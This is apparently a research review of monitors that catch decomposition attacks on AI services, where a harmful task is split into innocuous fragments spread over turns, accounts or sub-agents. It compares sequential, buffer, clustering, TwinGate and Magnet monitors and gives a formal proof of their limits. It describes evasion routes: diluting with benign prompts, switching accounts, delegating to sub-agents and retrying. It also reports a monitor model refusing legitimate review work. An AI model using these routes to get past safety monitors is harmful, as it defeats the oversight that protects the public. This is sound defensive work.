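| Quotes that another model picked out | The agent's suspiciousness | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The first and third monitors judge the same thing and differ mainly in how much they read, so they give the cleanest comparison. Reading the whole conversation raised recall from 78% to 94%. All nine models tested both ways had a higher AUC as sequential monitors than as single-message monitors, by 0.03 to 0.09. Even a two-billion-parameter model reached an AUC above 0.9 when it read the whole conversation. Mixing in benign requests lowered Gemma's recall by at most five points. These results support Yueh-Han and colleagues' claim that a cheap monitor can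 detect a decomposition attack when the whole attack is in one conversation.

The single-message monitor did surprisingly well, given that single-prompt filters struggled with fragments in earlier tests. This is probably because many steps in these conversations are harmful in themselves. In one conversation, the agent sends phishing emails to a company's staff and then logs in with the passwords it collects, and either action would look bad without any history. Such steps don't meet the condition that every fragment should be acceptable alone. If the tasks were split better, history would probably matter more, but every monitor would probably do worse.

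(Gemma also knew the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's messages, which could have made them easier to spot. Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 conversations without showing it the goal, and the sequential monitor's results barely changed.)

A false positive rate of 10% is also very high for a real service. With one attack in every 10,000 conversations, even a monitor with 96% recall would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. The researchers set the limit at 10% so that most of the monitors could work at all. At 2%, Gemma had no usable threshold in five of six tests of the three main monitors, because too many benign conversations had received the highest possible score. The tests covered decomposition and prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, catching 55% of the decomposition attacks with no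 false positives, but the researchers ran it on only a quarter of the conversations.

Most badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message that the agent had not yet sent. An early warning can help a defender, but attackers are hardest to distinguish from ordinary users early in a conversation. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitor that judged the tasks as a whole still flagged more than 80% of the conversations with most models. Blocking these conversations would prevent no harm, since the agent had already refused, but the flags might still be useful in an account's record because they show that the user made a harmful request.

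### When the record gets long

A sequential monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message has to read much more than a filter that reads each message once. Over 30 equally long messages, the monitor reads 465 messages in total, while the filter reads 30. Monitors also don't always make good use of the extra history. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), in which a coding agent spread a covert task over several proposed changes to a program. Showing monitors more history wasn't enough on its own to stop the attack, and the monitor that caught it kept track of how suspicion built up.

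In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in long agent transcripts. The agent had to work out from a user's emails how much she owed her friends and then pay them. In some transcripts it also broke a rule, for example by making three payments of $3,100 instead of one prohibited transfer of $9,500. The researchers padded the transcripts with ordinary activity, some to more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and asked monitors to rate from 1 to 5 how suspicious each one was.

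With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, bad transcripts scored reasonably far above benign ones when both were short, but the gap almost disappeared in the longest transcripts. This was largely because benign transcripts were wrongly rated as suspicious. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could rate them as more suspicious than bad ones.

Yang and colleagues dealt with this by having one model read the whole transcript and write a neutral ledger of the relevant facts, and a second model judge only the ledger. With Sonnet 4.5, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in the longest transcripts. It also stopped monitors from refusing the task. When asked directly to assess the split payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused at least 80% of the time at every transcript length, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.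 But because the ledger was worded neutrally, the second model sometimes failed to recognize a plain list of payments as a suspicious pattern.

The researchers wrote a separate ledger prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what the record-keeping model should look for. A service facing a decomposed request doesn't know the plan and can't easily tell which facts will matter later. The last monitor in the table of Gemma's results takes a more general approach, in which one model picks out at least five telling quotes and another scores them. In those much shorter conversations, its recall with Gemma was about the same as that of monitors that read everything, but with Qwen3.6 it was lower (86%, against 95% for judging the latest action with the full history). So separating the collection of evidence from the judging seems most useful when the history is too long for one model to handle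 well.

### From one conversation to one account

An account can hold hundreds of conversations, which may be too much text for a monitor to reread whenever a new request arrives. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues first tried a rolling window, which shows the monitor only an account's latest prompts. The monitor's context window could hold fewer than 100 prompts. The rolling window worked well when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but it failed when the attacker also sent many ordinary prompts, because these pushed earlier fragments of the harmful request out of the window.

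They therefore built a buffer that keeps prompts according to how suspicious they look, however old they are:

1. A version of Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of the attack, scores each prompt on its own.
2. The buffer keeps the 30 highest-scoring prompts out of as many as 400 from the account.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a judge model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious prompt, and labels the user as harmful or benign.
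4. If the label is harmful, the service denies the user's later requests.

The method needs fairly little storage and compute because the service has to store only a few prompts per user and run the judge once per request. With the trained Llama Guard 3 as the judge, AUC rose from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. With the larger Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but much better at detecting a pattern across 30 of them.

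These AUCs are still modest. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for single prompts, a judge that flags 1% of benign users catches about 21% of attackers if its AUC is 0.86, and about 12% if its AUC is 0.79. A mistake also does more harm here than in a single-prompt filter, because the user loses access to the service and not just to one answer.

Attackers can also dilute the buffer with benign prompts. Brown and colleagues found that this could still significantly raise the false positive rate of every classifier they considered. To see roughly why, suppose an attacker sends 12 fragments, and the first model's scores for fragments and harmless prompts follow two bell curves with an AUC of 0.76.

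- If the account has 40 prompts in all, the buffer keeps about 11 of the 12 fragments, along with 19 harmless prompts.
- If the account has 400 prompts, the buffer keeps only about four fragments, along with 26 harmless prompts.

The harmless prompts in the second buffer are the most suspicious-looking of nearly 400. The same selection makes innocent heavy users look suspicious. In this example, the 30 prompts kept from an innocent account with 400 prompts would score higher on average than a typical fragment. To keep catching attackers who dilute their requests with harmless prompts, the service has to lower its threshold, and then it flags more of these innocent users.

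The buffer also still depends on the first model judging each prompt alone. If that model can't distinguish fragments from harmless prompts at all, its selection is random, and the buffer keeps on average only one of the 12 fragments from an account with 400 prompts. Even a judge that is excellent at recognising what A, B and C add up to may then never receive them together.

Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users, drawing each user's prompts at random from harmful and harmless sets. This probably tests whether a judge can notice an unusual number of suspicious prompts more than whether it can reconstruct a particular plan. As in the single-prompt test, the harmless prompts were unusually similar to the harmful ones, so most real accounts might be easier to recognize as harmless. The models are from 2024, and a current judge might do better. The newer comparison by Pramod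 and colleagues doesn't settle whether it would, because each of its monitors reads a single transcript.

### One actor under one identity

All these monitors need an attacker's requests to arrive under one identity, which is a conversation for TurnGate and the sequential monitors and an account for the buffer. Brown and colleagues state this assumption. An attacker who opens a second account starts there with an empty buffer, and one who spreads 12 fragments evenly over four accounts leaves at most three in each.

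Automated attacks can break the assumption without involving more people. Pramod and colleagues point out that one agent can give each piece of a task to a different sub-agent. A monitor that reads each sub-agent's transcript separately again judges one piece at a time. The coordinating agent's transcript contains all the pieces, but the service never receives it if the attacker runs that agent on their own machine.

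Brown and colleagues reply that changing accounts creates problems for the attacker, who may need new payment details or another way to pass verification. Moving between accounts can also leave unusual patterns. They suggest that companies make disposable identities harder to get, for example with stronger identity or payment checks, but they leave the design of those checks to others.

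## Monitors that link requests across accounts

An attacker who uses a new account for each fragment leaves every account's buffer almost empty. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that resold access to Claude and managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. But all the requests still reach the same company, which could look for related fragments across all accounts.

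Linking requests across accounts can work if the fragments resemble each other, for example because they concern the same target. Anthropic has found coordinated accounts this way after the event. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, and a decomposed request may amount to a handful of conversations among millions.

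### The cost of searching everything

One approach is to give the entire log to a model with a large context window. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with Claude models. One version read every message across all sessions in order, and another judged each session separately. Both lost roughly half of their recall when an automated rewriter had softened the attacks so that no single session revealed them, even though the log fitted easily in the context window. A third version showed the model only the 50 most suspicious messages, and its recall held up. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set, but its results are consistent with the trouble that monitors had with long transcripts.

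So it seems better to find the few relevant past requests first and show only those to a model. A monitor can find them by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two texts, the monitor multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the products. A higher total means a closer match.

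If each embedding has d numbers and the service has stored N transcripts, comparing a new request with all of them takes about d × N multiplications. With 1,000 numbers and a million transcripts, that is a billion. Brown and colleagues think it would take too much computation to do this for every request, let alone to regroup all the transcripts each time. Their monitor instead compares each request with a summary of each group. With 5,000 groups, this would take five million multiplications.

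### Grouping requests as they arrive

The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1.
2. A second model computes an embedding of the conversation.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, which is roughly the average of the embeddings in it. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one, and the centre moves slightly towards it.
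4. The cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
5. If the request is fairly suspicious, or if its cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a judge model reads it together with the most suspicious conversations in the cluster. The judge then allows or refuses the request. Most requests go through without this review.

A cluster has enough evidence when several of its conversations exceed a minimum score and their scores add up to more than a set total. For example, if the service reviews a cluster once its five highest scores add up to 2, five requests from five accounts that each score 0.4 would trigger a review, even though each is too mild to block individually. The judge then examines the requests together. It is instructed to treat matching evidence from separate sessions as much stronger than repetition within one session.

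The list in each cluster works much like the per-account buffer, except that it holds similar requests rather than requests from one account. It has the same weakness, because it depends on scores the first monitor gives each conversation separately. If every fragment scores close to zero, the cluster never reaches the judge, however many fragments it holds.

### What grouping adds

Brown and colleagues built an attack to test this on. They gave a downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, a hard puzzle from a computer security competition, and it passed narrow pieces of the puzzle to GPT-5.2 agents that never saw the whole. On its own, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the ten puzzles, but with the agents' help it solved about 37%. A standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed in one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several.

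They then hid such attacks among conversations from ordinary coding and web-browsing agents. The standard and stateful monitors used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini (2025), and the same instructions about what to refuse. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
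| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better in each comparison, though it raised recall by only about ten percentage points. It made a larger difference for ordinary users, because the standard monitor had to refuse about twice as many benign conversations as the stateful one to catch 85% of attacks at the higher ratio.

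More background traffic also made it harder to catch attacks without refusing benign conversations. With ten benign conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor could catch about 85% of attacks while refusing roughly 3% of benign conversations. With 100 for each harmful one, it had to refuse 4.30%. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations, it would refuse about 1,170 benign ones.

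The monitor also caught attacks earlier. Brown and colleagues counted the harmful turns an attacker completed before the first refusal. At the higher ratio, state reduced the 99th percentile of this count, which describes the slowest cases, from 37.2 turns to 25.4, or by about 30%. They counted a missed attack at its full length, so this figure probably depends partly on how long the missed attacks were. An attacker who completes 25 harmful turns may already have most of what they wanted.

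For about 99% of requests, the stateful monitor took hardly any longer than the standard one. The other 1% had to wait for the judge. This is a sensible way to distribute the delay, provided that it doesn't always fall on the same people. Security professionals would probably wait more often than others, because their ordinary work produces higher scores.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

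Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Their attempts revealed that a single attack could end up in several neighbouring clusters, which delayed its review, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false positives. In response, Brown and colleagues made the monitor consult a set of related clusters and rank the evidence more carefully before showing it to the judge.

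The monitor's designers built it for split tasks and were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People attempting jailbreaks tend to reuse variants of the same prompt, even after changing accounts, so the variants end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged both jailbreaks and split tasks more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Extra text within one conversation increased the flagging rate only at first.

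The finding also suggests why decomposed requests may be harder to catch than jailbreaks. Someone working on a jailbreak may fail dozens of times and leave a similar prompt each time. The model answers a good fragment on the first attempt, so an attacker with three fragments may leave only three prompts. The attackers in the exercise also worked on the same set of puzzles, which probably made their attempts more alike than those of unrelated attackers. Brown and colleagues say that someone who works very hard to hide a task can still complete part of it.

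### When the pieces look unrelated

Grouping by meaning can miss pieces as different as those of the job fraud. A monitor can instead look for the attacker's habits. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who plants malicious instructions in the inputs of several AI agents within one organisation. They compared sessions by the order in which the agents used their tools and by small features of the writing, such as punctuation. Pairs of sessions from the same attack scored higher than unrelated pairs 82% of the time.

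That result is well above chance, but ten thousand sessions make about 50 million pairs, so a threshold that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 500,000 false links. If the scores for related and unrelated pairs follow bell curves of equal width, the same threshold would find only about 15% of the true links. Park and colleagues present their method as a second check on sessions after other defences have looked for attacks, not as the sole basis for deciding whether a session is harmful.

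*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to recognise when different-looking fragments serve the same aim. The monitor uses no account data and treats everyone's requests as a single anonymous stream.

TwinGate has two encoders, which are models that compute embeddings. The first learns from harmful tasks that other models have split into fragments. Training pulls together the embeddings of all the fragments that came from one task, along with the original harmful request. For a harmful text and another from the same task, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

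−ln( e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ) )

where s is the similarity of the two texts, the sum covers the first text's similarity sⱼ to every other text in the batch, and τ is a constant. Take a batch with one related fragment and one benign request, and set τ to 0.1. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is about 0.0003, and training changes very little. If they are the other way round, the result is about 8, and training pulls the fragment closer and pushes the benign request away.

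Training only pushes benign requests away and never pulls them towards each other, because ordinary requests about cooking, coding and travel have no common aim. Performance collapsed when the researchers grouped benign tasks in the same way as harmful ones. It also fell substantially when they left the original harmful requests out of the training data, which suggests that training needs each original request as a common point for grouping its fragments. They left the original requests out of the test stream because a real attacker would not send them.

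The first encoder tends to group too many requests together, so a popular harmless question could start to look like part of an attack. The second is an ordinary encoder left unchanged, or "frozen". When a request arrives, TwinGate uses the frozen encoder to check for an earlier request with almost the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the trained encoder to check for an earlier request with a similar aim, and blocks the new request if the match is close enough. It then stores the request and the decision.

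This protects people who repeat a question that TwinGate has already allowed, but it also means that an attacker's fragment and a matching benign request get the same decision. If an ordinary user asks a question first and gets an answer, an attacker who later asks it in nearly the same words gets one too. If TwinGate has already blocked the attacker's request, it also blocks an ordinary user who then asks the same question.

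### How well TwinGate worked

The researchers assembled more than 3.62 million requests. The data included 603,842 standalone benign requests, 250,625 benign tasks that models had split into pieces, and 8,681 harmful aims. The same three models split the harmful and benign tasks, so that TwinGate couldn't tell them apart by writing style. The researchers kept a harmful split only if its combined answers received the highest rating for harm. They kept a tenth of the aims out of training and used them for testing.

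TwinGate blocked at least one fragment of 77% of the harmful aims and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. When TwinGate required two or three similar earlier requests before blocking, it missed more attacks and reacted later.

| Similar earlier requests needed | Harmful aims caught | Average position of first block |
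|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

An average of 2.65 is late for a task with only three pieces, but it may still be early enough if the last piece is the one the attacker can't do without.

A false positive rate of 0.2% is far lower than the conversation monitors' rates, but it applies to every request, so the service would block up to 2,000 of every million benign requests. At 1,000 requests a second, a rate the researchers used to test the database, that is as many as 170,000 benign requests a day.

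TwinGate also cut the success rate of an automated attacker that could keep trying, from about 99% with no defence to 9%. The attacker succeeded at most 18% of the time when it could exploit full knowledge of the system. More attempts didn't help it much, partly because each failed attempt added another harmful request to the database. TwinGate performed only slightly worse on fragments from a splitting model it hadn't seen in training.

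The system is fast because its encoders are small. On four GPUs, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, compared with about 200 for a typical filter, and 99% of requests took less than 0.3 seconds. It doesn't need the main model's answer, so it can run while that model is still reading the request.

Unlike Brown and colleagues' monitor, TwinGate compares each request with everything it has stored. One GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold about six million past requests with almost no loss of speed. At seven million, the memory was full and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 0.84 seconds. At 1,000 requests a second, six million requests is only 100 minutes of traffic. Storing a week's worth would need about 100 times as much memory, so an attacker could wait until the service had deleted the earlier fragments.

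To shrink the database, the researchers merged similar old requests into single entries and deleted those that had gone longest without a match. Even when they placed the fragments as far apart as possible, TwinGate worked almost as well with a database a quarter the size of the full stream, but much worse with one a tenth the size. Cutting storage to a quarter is useful, but to cover a month of traffic, a service still has to store about a week's worth of entries. The researchers also point out that keeping users' requests for a long time raises privacy concerns.

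### Adding up what a user has obtained

A monitor can use similarity to find requests that may belong together, but similarity doesn't show whether the answers together provide a harmful capability. The monitor in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) checks for this by keeping a list of the harmful capabilities that a user has obtained over many sessions. It groups sessions by user ID, so it doesn't link separate accounts, but a service could apply the same checklist to any sessions it has linked.

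Experts write down the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the sessions, keeping a 1 wherever any session has one. If an attack needs A, B and C, and a user's three sessions produce 100, 000 and 010, the combined record is 110, which means the user has two of the three components. Magnet flags the user when the record contains at least a set share of any attack's components.

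Harmless sessions add only zeros, and repeated answers change nothing, so an attacker can't push A out of the record by sending hundreds of ordinary requests. Reviewers can also use the record to understand a flag, since it shows which components the user has obtained and in which sessions. But it works only for attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. An attacker whose plan is new, or needs components missing from the list, leaves no trace in the record.

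Isak and Dressman first tested whether splitting a task across sessions helps an attacker. They gave nine models the steps of two harmful tasks and measured how often the models completed at least half of the items on a scoring list. The models did so in 18.7% of runs when the steps came in one prompt, 26% when they came over several turns, and 37.4% when they came in separate sessions. The pattern didn't hold for every model, and splitting made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

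They then tested three monitors on 336 scenarios, half of them attacks. Besides Magnet, there was one that judged each session separately and one that showed a judge the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| Monitor | Attacks caught, of 168 | Benign scenarios flagged, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 (1.8%) |
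| Most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 (3.6%) |

Looking across sessions clearly helped. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the monitor that selected suspicious messages, a difference that could easily be chance. A further test, in which attackers padded their history with repeated material, is better evidence for Magnet. At the heaviest padding, its recall was 66%, compared with 43% for the other monitor. Isak and Dressman covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon, and assumed that the attacker kept to one account and didn't adapt.

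### What counts as a catch

The three recall figures look comparable, but they measure different things.

| Monitor | What links the requests | What counts as a catch | Benign material in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Similar content | Refusing any harmful request in the attack | Coding and web-browsing agents |
| TwinGate | Similar aim | Blocking any fragment | General questions and split-up harmless tasks |
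| Magnet | User ID | Flagging the user | Real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks |

With the first two, a single refusal counts as success, even if the attacker rewords the request and gets the missing piece a minute later. Refusals that happen by chance also count. A monitor that refused 2.72% of all conversations at random would still "catch" about 24% of attacks that use ten conversations, because each attack gives it ten chances. Chance refusals may account for some of the recall of both the standard and stateful monitors in Brown and colleagues' test. They matter much less for TwinGate, because at 0.2% a random filter would catch only about 1% of attacks with five fragments.

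Magnet's standard for a catch is stricter in one way, since it has to recognise what a user has put together. But flagging a user may not stop an attack, because the user may already have half the components by then. The figures don't show how early the flags came.

### How rare attacks are

In Magnet's test, half the scenarios were attacks. TwinGate's full dataset has about 98 benign tasks or standalone requests for each harmful aim, which is close to the higher ratio that Brown and colleagues used. Nobody outside the companies knows the ratio on a real service, but attacks are probably far rarer there.

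Suppose again that one request or conversation in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and that each attack consists of five requests or conversations. If the published rates held, TwinGate would block about 130 benign requests for each attack it caught. Brown and colleagues' monitor, at the setting with a 1.47% false positive rate, would refuse about 1,100 benign conversations for each attack it caught. If one user in 10,000 were an attacker, Magnet would flag about 480 innocent users for each attacker it caught. This last figure is perhaps the most worrying, because a flagged user may lose access, which is worse than having a request blocked.

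The published rates may not hold, because related requests also become harder to find as traffic grows. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used a million real chat messages to look for groups of accounts that were secretly working together to copy a model's abilities. Ordinary users form groups too, for example when hundreds of students work on the same homework problem or a company's staff share a template. A monitor can detect an attack only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group.

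As the attackers' share of accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%, one detector's success rate fell from 100% to zero. The attacking accounts would still have looked suspicious enough as a group, but the detector no longer picked the right accounts to examine. Khilar found no usable detector when attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or less. On a service with 100,000 accounts, fifty attacking accounts would be 0.05% of the total. The attacks in this study used many similar requests, so a request decomposed into a few dissimilar pieces would probably be even harder to find.

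The kind of benign data matters as much as the amount. TwinGate removed duplicates and anything a safety filter had flagged, which left out many of the popular questions and borderline requests that a real service receives. Brown and colleagues used mostly ordinary software work, with few people doing legitimate security testing. A monitor can do well on such data by learning which subjects attackers ask about. The task is much harder when ordinary users want the same pieces. Sun and colleagues later tested adapted versions of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' monitor on matched benign requests, and both blocked virtually nothing within the limits on false positives.

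## What happens when accounts cannot be linked

Sun, Zhao and colleagues, who retested the clustering monitor and TwinGate in August 2026, also proved that interpreting requests more accurately would not remove all of the monitors' difficulty. If attackers can use accounts that the service can't link, and ordinary users ask for the same pieces, a monitor that has only the request log must turn away ordinary users to stop attackers. The proof shows how many requests the monitor must wrongly block for each reduction in attack success.

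### Groups and coalitions

A service can link some requests, for example because they came from one account or arrived by the same route. Sun and colleagues call a set of such requests a linkable group. An access coalition is whoever receives a set of answers and can combine them.

Linkable groups and access coalitions often differ. One person with three unconnected accounts forms three linkable groups but one access coalition. The same is true of three friends who each have an account and share what they learn. Twenty employees who use the same login but never share answers form one linkable group and twenty access coalitions.

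Answers A, B and C are dangerous only when all three go to one person or to people working together. But a monitor can track answers only within some grouping, such as an account, or across the whole service. Tracking by account misses a person who uses three accounts. If the monitor instead combines answers across the whole service, it will soon find A, B and C among those given to unrelated users, even when nobody is attacking.

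### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose three new accounts ask for A, B and C on the same afternoon. All three might belong to an attacker who puts the answers together, or they might belong to a student, a systems administrator and a hobbyist who have never met. The wording, times and account details are the same in both cases.

The monitor receives the request for A first. Its log is the same in both worlds, so it makes the same decision in both. (If it decides partly at random, assume that it draws the same random numbers.) When the request for B arrives, the log and the earlier decision still match, so the monitor again makes the same decision in both worlds. The same is true for C. If it allows all three requests, the attacker completes the task. If it blocks B, it also needlessly blocks the administrator's request in the other world.

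A better language model wouldn't help, because the argument covers anything a monitor can compute from the log. Sun and colleagues extend the proof to embeddings, summaries, suspicion scores, activations and draft answers, and even to a monitor that keeps retraining on the traffic. These are the same in both worlds because they come from the same requests. An output filter could still make an answer less detailed, but it would do so for everyone who asked.

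The argument shows that the requests could come from an attacker or from ordinary users, but it doesn't show that the two cases are equally common. If three such requests on one afternoon nearly always came from an attacker, a monitor could block them and seldom be wrong. To calculate how often blocking would be wrong, Sun and colleagues need a further assumption about the ordinary users who ask for the same things.

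### The price of blocking

Suppose that over some period, three accounts ask for A, five for B and two for C. Any of the 30 possible trios could be an attacker's, so a defender who wants to be certain of stopping the attack has to block at least one request in every trio. Blocking both requests for C does this with the fewest blocked requests.

Most services would accept some risk to turn away fewer people. Assume the attacker tries each piece once, and nothing in the log distinguishes the attacker's request for C from the ordinary ones. If the monitor blocks the attacker's request with probability q, it must also block each ordinary request for C with probability q. With n ordinary requests for C, it wrongly blocks nq of them on average.

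Spreading the blocks over all three pieces doesn't make this cheaper, because the chance of stopping at least one piece is never more than the sum of the chances for each. The defender does best to concentrate on the piece that the fewest ordinary users want. To protect several tasks equally, the defender adds up the number of ordinary requests for the rarest piece of each task. Call the total D. Stopping every task with probability q costs at least Dq, so a budget of B wrongly blocked requests (B is now the budget, not the piece) buys q = B/D. This gives

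attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Suppose there are two tasks to protect, and ordinary users send 8 requests for the rarest piece of one and 12 for the rarest piece of the other, so D is 20. If the service accepts five wrongly blocked requests on average, attacks succeed 75% of the time (1 − 5/20). The service can achieve this with a single random draw that blocks every request for both rare pieces with probability one quarter and otherwise blocks nothing.

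It could also draw separately for each task. An attacker would still have a 75% chance of getting each one, but an attacker satisfied with either would get at least one about 94% of the time.

With more ordinary users, the filter must wrongly block more requests to reduce attack success by the same amount. If ordinary users send twice as many requests, D becomes 40, and the same five wrong blocks leave attack success at 87.5%.

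Most of the formula's assumptions favor the defender. It assumes that the defender has a list of every task worth protecting, knows exactly which piece each request is for, and knows which piece is rarest. But it also treats every piece as part of only one task, which can overstate the defender's burden because blocking a shared piece can protect several tasks at once. Sun and colleagues calculated that if 80% of the pieces in their benchmark were shared, the burden of stopping every attack would be about a quarter smaller.

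### Building matched benign requests

To put numbers into the formula, Sun and colleagues needed ordinary requests that asked for exactly the same things as an attacker's fragments. They invented 500 cybersecurity programming tasks, ran them only in an isolated test environment, and set aside nine for developing the method. They kept a task only if it met their conditions for a decomposed request. Two commercial models had to refuse the whole task, and a downloadable model with its refusals removed played the attacker. The pieces and the assembled program also had to pass automatic tests.

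Of the remaining 491 tasks, 262 qualified. The others dropped out because a piece or the assembled program didn't work.

Language models then wrote alternative requests for each fragment, setting them in benign contexts and varying the language, organisation and tone. A request counted as matched only if the service's answer passed the same tests as the answer to the original fragment. This happened about 59% of the time. The test is much stricter than choosing benign requests on a similar subject.

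The main set consists of the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten matched requests. It has 365 pieces and 11,393 matched benign requests. In each run, one request for each piece is assigned to the attacker and the others to ordinary users. These assignments rotate between runs while the text stays the same, so a monitor can't learn that a particular wording belongs to the attacker.

### When ordinary users are recognisable

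Suppose first that every ordinary user uses a fresh account, just as the attacker does. Adding up the rarest pieces of the 91 tasks gives a D of 1,998. Stopping every attack therefore means denying 1,998 of the 11,393 matched benign requests, or 17.54%. If the service limits denials to 1%, attack success stays at about 94%.

Stopping attackers blocks far fewer legitimate requests when ordinary users keep returning under the same identity. For example, suppose a software company needs piece A every week. A monitor can block each new account's first request for A and allow later ones. The company loses one request, while an attacker who tries only once from a new account gets nothing.

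In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tried, all the ordinary requests for a piece came from one lasting group. To stop every attack, the monitor then had to deny only one ordinary request per task, or 91 out of 11,393 (about 0.80%). The requests were the same as in the case where it had to deny many more, and only the accounts they came from were different.

Real traffic probably lies in between. Sun and colleagues tried 800 random ways of assigning ordinary requests to as many as 256 groups, with denials limited to 1%. Median attack success was 80%, and it fell between 36% and 91% for nine-tenths of the groupings. They present these groupings as test conditions and don't claim that any resembles a real service.

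### Second attempts

So far the attacker has had only one attempt at each piece. Retrying is effective against a filter that blocks at random. If the filter blocks 21% of requests for each of three pieces, an attacker with one attempt at each succeeds 49% of the time. A second attempt at any blocked piece raises this to 87%, and a third to 97%.

A better defender would choose one piece and block it every time. But ordinary users retry as well, and each of their retries adds another wrongly blocked request. If everyone gives up after R attempts, the best the defender can do is

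attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β]))

Here β is the share of ordinary requests for the pieces, including retries, that the service blocks, and d is the smallest share of ordinary users it would have to leave without an answer to stop every attack. With one attempt, the formula reduces to 1 − β/d, the earlier result in shares instead of counts.

With a β of 1% and a d of 0.0506, which matches the median of the random groupings, attack success is about 80% after one attempt, 90% after two and 98.75% after sixteen. Even in the most favourable arrangement, where 0.80% was enough to stop every attack, a 1% limit leaves attack success at 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

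This increase depends on whether the service limits the share of requests it blocks or the share of people it shuts out completely. When people can try sixteen times, the service must block all sixteen requests to keep one person from getting an answer. Under a 1% limit on blocked requests, it then shuts out only 0.063% of ordinary users, compared with 1% when everyone had one attempt. If the service instead limited the share of people shut out, attack success would stay at about 80% however often people retried. Sun and colleagues give both versions. The second seems closer to what a customer cares about, though having to try fifteen times before getting an answer is also a burden.

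Attackers learn what gets through by seeing which requests the filter allows or blocks, but defenders can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an ordinary user.

### Testing ten policies

The formulas describe an ideal defender who always knows which piece a request is for. Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including no defence, to see how close practical monitors come to this ideal. Each policy could deny at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests from real chat logs. They chose each policy's threshold on separate tasks and then left it unchanged.

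The table gives the results with one attempt per piece, first on test tasks from the main set and then on 11 families of tasks that were not used to build or tune the defences.

| Policy | Attack success, main set | Matched requests denied | Attack success, new families | Matched requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
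| Granite Guardian, a single-request filter | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative monitor | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.73% |
| Judge with a list of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.04% |
| Ledger with a separate judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.56% |
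| Exact ledger for the whole service | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | 25.49% |

On the main set, the best policy within both limits was the cumulative monitor, which still left attack success at 97.64%. It blocked 0.65% of the attacker's fragments and 0.64% of the matched benign requests, so it barely distinguished between them. Each task has about four fragments, so blocking 0.65% of fragments at random would stop about 2.5% of tasks, close to the monitor's 2.36%.

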